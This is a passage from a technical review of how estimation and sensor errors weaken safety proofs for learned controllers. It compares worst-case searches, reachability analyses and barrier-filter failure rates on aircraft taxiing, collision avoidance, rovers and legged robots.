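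Even if the mix of conditions never changes, the coverage is an average over that mix. If one run in 20 takes place at dusk, a 95% bound could fail in every dusk run. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that guaranteeing coverage separately for every possible condition is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions. With a few known conditions, an engineer can calibrate a separate bound for each, but a 99% bound for dusk requires at least 99 runs at dusk.

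## How much does a state-feedback proof overstate safety?

Given a bound on the estimation error e, an engineer can compare a loop whose controller reads the true state x with the same loop when the controller reads x + e. Three quantities can express the difference.

- Set shrinkage: let S(E) be the set of starting states from which the loop stays safe under every error of size at most E. A state-feedback proof certifies S(0), and the shrinkage is the share of S(0) that is missing from S(E).
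- Smallest harmful error: for one starting state that is safe with perfect readings, this is the smallest E at which some sequence of errors leads to failure.
- Failure rate: this is the share of runs from S(0) that fail when the errors come from a real estimator or a realistic noise model.

Set shrinkage and the smallest harmful error describe the same worst case. If the verifier is exact, a starting state belongs to S(E) whenever its smallest harmful error is larger than E. The failure rate depends on how often harmful sequences occur, so it can be tiny even when the worst case is bad.

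The scalar loop shows how much the three can differ. For the last row, each reading has an error of 0.2 with probability 1/8, an error of −0.2 with probability 1/8, and no error otherwise.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Set shrinkage over 3 steps, errors up to 0.2 | 0% | 51% |
| Set shrinkage over unlimited time, errors up to 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Smallest harmful error from x = 0, 3 steps | 0.91 | 0.24 |
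| Smallest harmful error from x = 0, unlimited time | 0.6 | 0.158 |
| Failure rate from x = 0, 5 steps, random errors | 0 | 1 in 16,384 |

For k = 1.9, the state-feedback proof looks worthless when judged by set shrinkage, because no starting state is safe forever under errors of up to 0.2. Yet almost no five-step run fails. Failure by the fifth step requires five full-size errors in a row with alternating signs, and a batch of 10,000 simulated runs would probably not include one.

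The results also depend on the time horizon. Over three steps, the same loop keeps half of its certified set and tolerates an error of 0.24, so figures for different horizons aren't comparable. How much the set shrinks also depends on the verifier. A loose verifier removes starting states from which no real run would fail, and this loss looks like an effect of the sensor.

### The least noise that causes a failure

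For a network that chooses from a fixed list of actions, a tree search can compute the smallest sensor error that can cause harm from a given starting state. The plant's next state depends only on its current state and the action, so sensor noise has no effect unless it changes the network's choice.

The root of the tree is the starting state, and every node has one branch per action. Each branch is labelled with the smallest measurement error that would make the network choose that action in that state. The search finds this error by calling nnenum, a neural network verifier, with larger and smaller distances. Each call determines whether any reading within the given distance of the true state leads to the action. The search narrows the error down to within 0.01% of each variable's range.

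The noise level a path needs is the largest sensor error that any of its branches needs, since a sensor whose errors reach that size could produce every error on the path. The search always extends the path that needs the least noise. It begins with the actions the network takes on exact readings, which need none. Once those reach the step limit without a failure, it moves to the branch that needs the next lowest level. The first path to reach an unsafe state therefore needs the least noise of any path that can. If an engineer stops the search early, the result still shows that the loop tolerates any noise below the level the search has reached.

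If the plant model can run backwards in time, the search can also start from a collision and look for a safe state that leads to it.

The proof covers only one starting state (or one collision state) and, when the search runs forwards, a limited number of steps. It doesn't cover the starting states in between, which were searched by sampling or by Bayesian optimisation, a method that chooses the next state to try using a statistical model of the results so far. On an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the optimisation did not consistently find the worst case. It settled on 0.65% of the sensor range, although a collision on the sampling grid needed only 0.63%.

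The developers considered only starting states that were safe without noise. That excluded many states of a simulated lunar lander, which crashed even with perfect readings. In the other three systems, the least harmful noise was:

- 0.63% of each variable's range for aircraft collision avoidance
- 1.6% for the cart with a pole, over 15 steps
- 7.1% for an aircraft flying in formation, in searches from 16 starting states.

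It is hard to judge whether a real sensor is good enough from an error given as a percentage of the sensor's range. For the angles in the collision-avoidance system, 0.63% is about 2.3°. If only the bearing to the other aircraft is noisy, it takes an error of 5° to cause a collision. For the formation flight, 7.1% is just under 100 feet. The aircraft in that task start 500 feet apart, and coming within 150 feet counts as a collision.

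None of the failures came from a single bad reading. In collision avoidance and formation flight, most of the failing paths needed noise at more than three quarters of their steps. This doesn't show that one bad reading is harmless. The search minimises the largest error, not the number of errors, so it tends to find many small errors rather than one large one.

The cart-pole results also show that an ordinary attack can be a misleading test of robustness. The developers ran three published attack methods 50 times each on a case where the search had found a minimum of 1.6%.

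| Method | First success | Always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-noise search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Trained adversary | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Attack on the most critical steps | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Attack timed by the network's preference between actions | 14.7% | 23.9% |

An engineer who relied on either of the last two would have overestimated the tolerable noise by a factor of eight or nine.

The search requires a finite list of actions, while most of the controllers in the earlier sections produce continuous commands. For the formation flight, the developers had trained a version of the controller with 16 actions. When they fed the worst noise sequences found for that version to the original continuous controller, the aircraft came close to the collision radius but never crossed it. The continuous controller may be more robust, but this test can't show that, because the noise was optimized against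 a different network.

### Worst-case estimates in Hamilton-Jacobi analysis

Lin and colleagues work with continuous commands and cover every starting state on a grid. They begin by composing the sensor h, the estimator q and the controller π into one system:

ẋ = f(x, π(q(h(x), e)), w)

The only outside inputs left are the error e and the disturbance w, and both can be treated as an adversary's moves. The value function V(x, t) is now the worst case over both, and it solves

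min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V = l at the horizon

where l is again the signed distance to the failure set and H, the Hamiltonian, is the fastest rate at which the adversary can push the state towards lower values:

H = min over e and w of ∇V · f(x, π(q(h(x), e)), w)

With a perfect estimate, e drops out and the equation gives the ordinary true-state result. The minimisation over e is difficult because it has to run through the whole controller at every grid point and time.

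For simple controllers the minimum has a formula. In the taxiing loop, the steering command affects only the heading, so the worst error depends on the sign of ∂V/∂θ. If a larger heading is safer, the worst errors are the ones that lower the steering command most. Both gains are negative, so these are the largest positive errors in position and heading. (The paper's formula has a sine where it needs the sign function, probably a misprint.)

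For a neural network controller, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the command over all allowed errors at each grid point, then let the adversary pick any command within the bounds. This can only lower H, so the analysis stays sound. When a single command enters the dynamics linearly, as on their rover, the only added conservatism comes from slack in the network bounds, because the worst command is at one end of its range. With several commands, the adversary could also combine extremes that no single error produces.

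Lin and colleagues applied the exact version to an aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. They measured the network's errors on test images and computed bounds that covered increasing shares of those errors. The starting state was certified safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the test errors, but it was no longer safe with bounds that covered 99.7%.

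How large are those bounds? The steering law gives an estimate. For small angles, a constant error is the worst case over this horizon, and the aircraft then settles where

p = −(e_p + 0.59e_θ)

with the position error e_p in metres and the heading error e_θ in degrees. It leaves the runway when this reaches 10 m, for example with errors of about 7 m and 5°. The loop therefore tolerates large errors, and the certificate fails because roughly three test images in a thousand produce errors beyond bounds of about that size.

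The 99.68% applies to a single picture, so it is not the probability of a safe run. If the camera took one picture per second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain an error outside the bounds, and the proof would not cover those runs. Most of them would probably still be safe, because an error has to persist for many seconds to carry the aircraft 10 m sideways.

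Retuning can recover some of the lost safety, since other pairs of gains kept the same start safe at 99.7% coverage. But a much larger position gain made the aircraft overcorrect and leave the runway, and a much larger heading gain let it drift off while its estimated heading looked correct. The formula accounts for the drift because the 0.59 is the ratio of the heading gain to the position gain.

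### Random tests and loose verifiers

Lin and colleagues' second example is a rover that drives among obstacles at night. It tracks its position by comparing successive camera images, and in the dark its error bound grows by 0.1 m in each direction and 0.02 radians in heading every second. Switching on the headlights resets the error but uses a lot of energy.

For the predictive controller on this rover, they compared the exact analysis with 10,000 random runs from every grid state. The random runs missed many unsafe states, and an engineer could not have detected this by checking for convergence, because the estimates had stopped changing after a tenth of the runs. The exact analysis also produced error sequences that led to collisions from states the random test had marked as safe. As in the scalar loop, independently sampled errors rarely stay in the harmful direction long enough to cause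 a failure.

The unsafe sets for a network trained to imitate this controller were even larger. Part of that increase comes from imperfect imitation and part from loose network bounds, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

The rover example also shows a practical use for a true-state proof. Lin and colleagues treat the unsafe set for perfect estimates as the obstacle, then compute how soon the rover could enter it as the estimation error grows. The rover can drive in the dark until then and still be in a state that the true-state proof covers when it switches on its lights. With the resulting policy, the rover stayed safe when it started from states that had led to collisions without lights.

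Lin and colleagues tested how much of an apparent loss of safety comes from the verifier. Their test used a rover with one obstacle, a small ReLU network, and errors of up to 0.5 m in each direction and 0.1 radians in heading. They computed the unsafe set with their own method and with NNV 2.0, a verifier that propagates sets step by step. For a horizon of 0.5 seconds, the unsafe set had a volume of 27.4 m²·rad with their method and 50.9 with NNV 2.0. For 2.5 seconds, the volumes were 115.3 and 365.3.

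For the same network and errors, NNV's unsafe sets were thus 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the Hamilton-Jacobi sets. At the longest horizon, they covered 29% of the state space, compared with 9%. Enclosing the set in a box after every step explains only part of the excess. At a one-second horizon, NNV's set was 2.4 times as large with the boxes and still twice as large without them. The version without boxes was impractical to compute for longer horizons. However, NNV's sets are guaranteed enclosures, while the Hamilton-Jacobi sets are computed on a grid and have some numerical error.

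The obstacle itself accounts for about 20 of the 115.3. Lin and colleagues did not publish the volume for the same rover with perfect estimates, so we can't tell how much of the rest comes from estimation error.

Both examples take the modular approach, treating errors as additive and memoryless and leaving filter dynamics out of the analysis. The rover's actual error accumulates and can't jump freely from one moment to the next, so some of the states the analysis labels unsafe may be safe in practice.

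### The same taxiing controller with perfect and camera estimates

Chakraborty and Bansal made a more direct comparison for taxiing, keeping the real perception network and replacing only its output. They computed the backward reachable tube twice on the same grid, once with the network's estimates from simulated images and once with the exact position and heading.

The unsafe set for perfect estimates lay entirely inside the one for camera-based estimates. This had to be checked, because a particular estimator's errors can improve safety. For example, an aircraft near the edge steers back harder if it overestimates its outward heading. Only a worst-case analysis that includes zero error is guaranteed to give an unsafe set at least as large as the true-state one.

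Most of the additional unsafe states were near the runway's edges, where little of the runway is in the camera's view if the aircraft points outwards. The unsafe set was symmetric about the centreline with perfect estimates, but larger on the right with the camera, which is on the right wing and has a worse view of the runway from that side.

One patch of unsafe states arose because, from certain positions about 110 m along the runway, the network misidentified a painted side marking as the centreline, and the controller steered the aircraft along it and off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied normally. At night the marking was too dark to cause this error, but the centreline was also hard to see, which made other starting states unsafe. A random search took 145 simulations on average to find one of the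 daytime marking failures.

The paper plots the two sets but gives no volumes, although both are on the same grid and the shrinkage would be easy to compute. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), reports that 25.75% of the state space was unsafe with the camera. But that figure includes starting states from which the system would fail whatever the estimate, and the follow-up gives no matching figure for perfect estimates. In one test, whenever a classifier flagged an image as dangerous, the controller kept the same steering law but switched to a simulated position fix, made by adding random noise to the true values. The unsafe set became much smaller, but the follow-up shows this only as a plot.

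The follow-up also explains why accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. Chakraborty and colleagues marked every image on which the network's error exceeded a threshold and compared the marks with the unsafe set. The aircraft recovered from some starts despite large errors and left the runway from others despite small ones. Raising or lowering the threshold didn't fix the mismatch. Disagreement among five separately trained networks was no better, since in some unsafe states all five gave the same wrong answer.

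### Failure rates as the error grows

Safety filters provide the clearest data on failure rates, because researchers can feed a wrong estimate to a filter designed for the true state and count the collisions. In Paudel and Borquez's radio-beacon example, 61.3% of runs with such a filter ended in a collision.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) varies the size of the estimation error. In its simulations, a quadrotor with 12 state variables had to fly past an obstacle of radius 0.25 m. The quadrotor's state estimate had a random bias that stayed constant during each run. Each rate below comes from 1,000 runs.

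| Controller | Collisions, bias parameter 0.10 | Collisions, bias parameter 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 81.9% |
| Standard barrier filter | 0.1% | 17.7% |
| Robust barrier, adapted gains | 0% | 15.7% |
| Robust barrier, larger fixed gains | 0% | 3.8% |
| New filter with a worst-case drift term | 0% | 0% |

Tripling the bias raised the number of runs in which the standard filter collided from 1 to 177. An engineer who tested it only at the smaller bias would have concluded that the true-state design was good enough.

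Without a filter, collisions became less frequent as the error grew. The unfiltered controller flies straight at a goal behind the obstacle, and a large enough sideways bias makes it miss both the obstacle and the goal. A low failure rate can therefore come from errors that happen to point in a harmless direction.

The new filter takes the worst value of F, the part of the barrier condition that doesn't depend on the command, over all possible states. It evaluates G, the effect of the command, only at the estimate. This gives no guarantee in advance, but after choosing a command the filter can check whether the margin covers the possible error in G. At the larger bias, the filter increased the average flight time only from 4.50 to 4.58 seconds. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

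Rober and colleagues also tested a walking robot, the Unitree Go2, which had to pass two obstacles. The robot's own motion tracking underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways bias of 15 cm. The robot collided in 3 of 10 trials with the standard filter and in none with a learned version of the new filter, which has no formal guarantee. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would still happen with the standard one about a tenth of the time, so the difference could be due to chance.

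A motion-capture system recorded the robot's true position throughout, but the paper reports no trials in which the standard filter used that position. Without such trials, we can't tell how much the collisions were due to the wrong estimate rather than other causes, such as the simplified model of how the robot walks.

Daş and colleagues came close to a paired test with their tracked robot. In simulation with exact readings, their adaptive filter lowered both robustness gains to almost zero and kept the robot safe. The real robot estimated its position from a camera and inertial sensors, and it fell off the platform when the same kind of filter ran with both gains at zero. But the real tracks and motors differ from the simulated ones, and the filter's settings also changed between the two tests.

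### Which comparisons are like for like

| Loop | Error | Measure | With the true state | With the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, 3 noisy readings | 0.63% of range | smallest harmful error | safe | collision |
| Cart with a pole, 15 steps | 1.6% of range | smallest harmful error | safe | failure |
| Formation flight, 16 actions | 7.1% of range | smallest harmful error | safe | collision |
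| Taxiing, Lin and colleagues | bounds covering 99.7% of test errors | one starting state | certified | not safe |
| Taxiing, Chakraborty and Bansal | the camera network's own | unsafe set | smaller, plotted only | larger, plotted only |
| Quadrotor, Rober and colleagues | bias parameter 0.30 | failure rate | no figure | 17.7% |
| Walking robot, Rober and colleagues | drift up to 18%, bias 15 cm | failure rate | no trials | 3 of 10 |
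| Tracked robot, Daş and colleagues | camera and inertial tracking | one run | safe, in simulation | fell |
| Car near a beacon, Paudel and Borquez | Kalman filter's own | failure rate | no figure | 61.3% |
| Rover, Lin and colleagues | up to 0.5 m and 0.1 rad | unsafe volume, 2.5 s | no figure | 115.3 m²·rad |

Only the first five rows, all from simulations or models, compare the same loop with and without estimation error, and none quantifies how much the set shrinks. The hardware trials, including those with the Segway, compare different filters on the same imperfect estimates, so they measure how much a better filter helps, not how much the true-state proof overstated safety.

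The two pendulum proofs in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* don't provide another comparison, because their controllers, torque limits and verified boxes all differ.

None of the five like-for-like rows has a Kalman filter or an observer in the loop. In the minimum-noise searches, the network takes the noisy measurements directly as input, and the taxiing network estimates the position from each image separately. The most common arrangement in deployed machines is a learned controller behind a filter with memory, and the scalar example is the only such loop here with exact figures for both the state-feedback and output-feedback versions.
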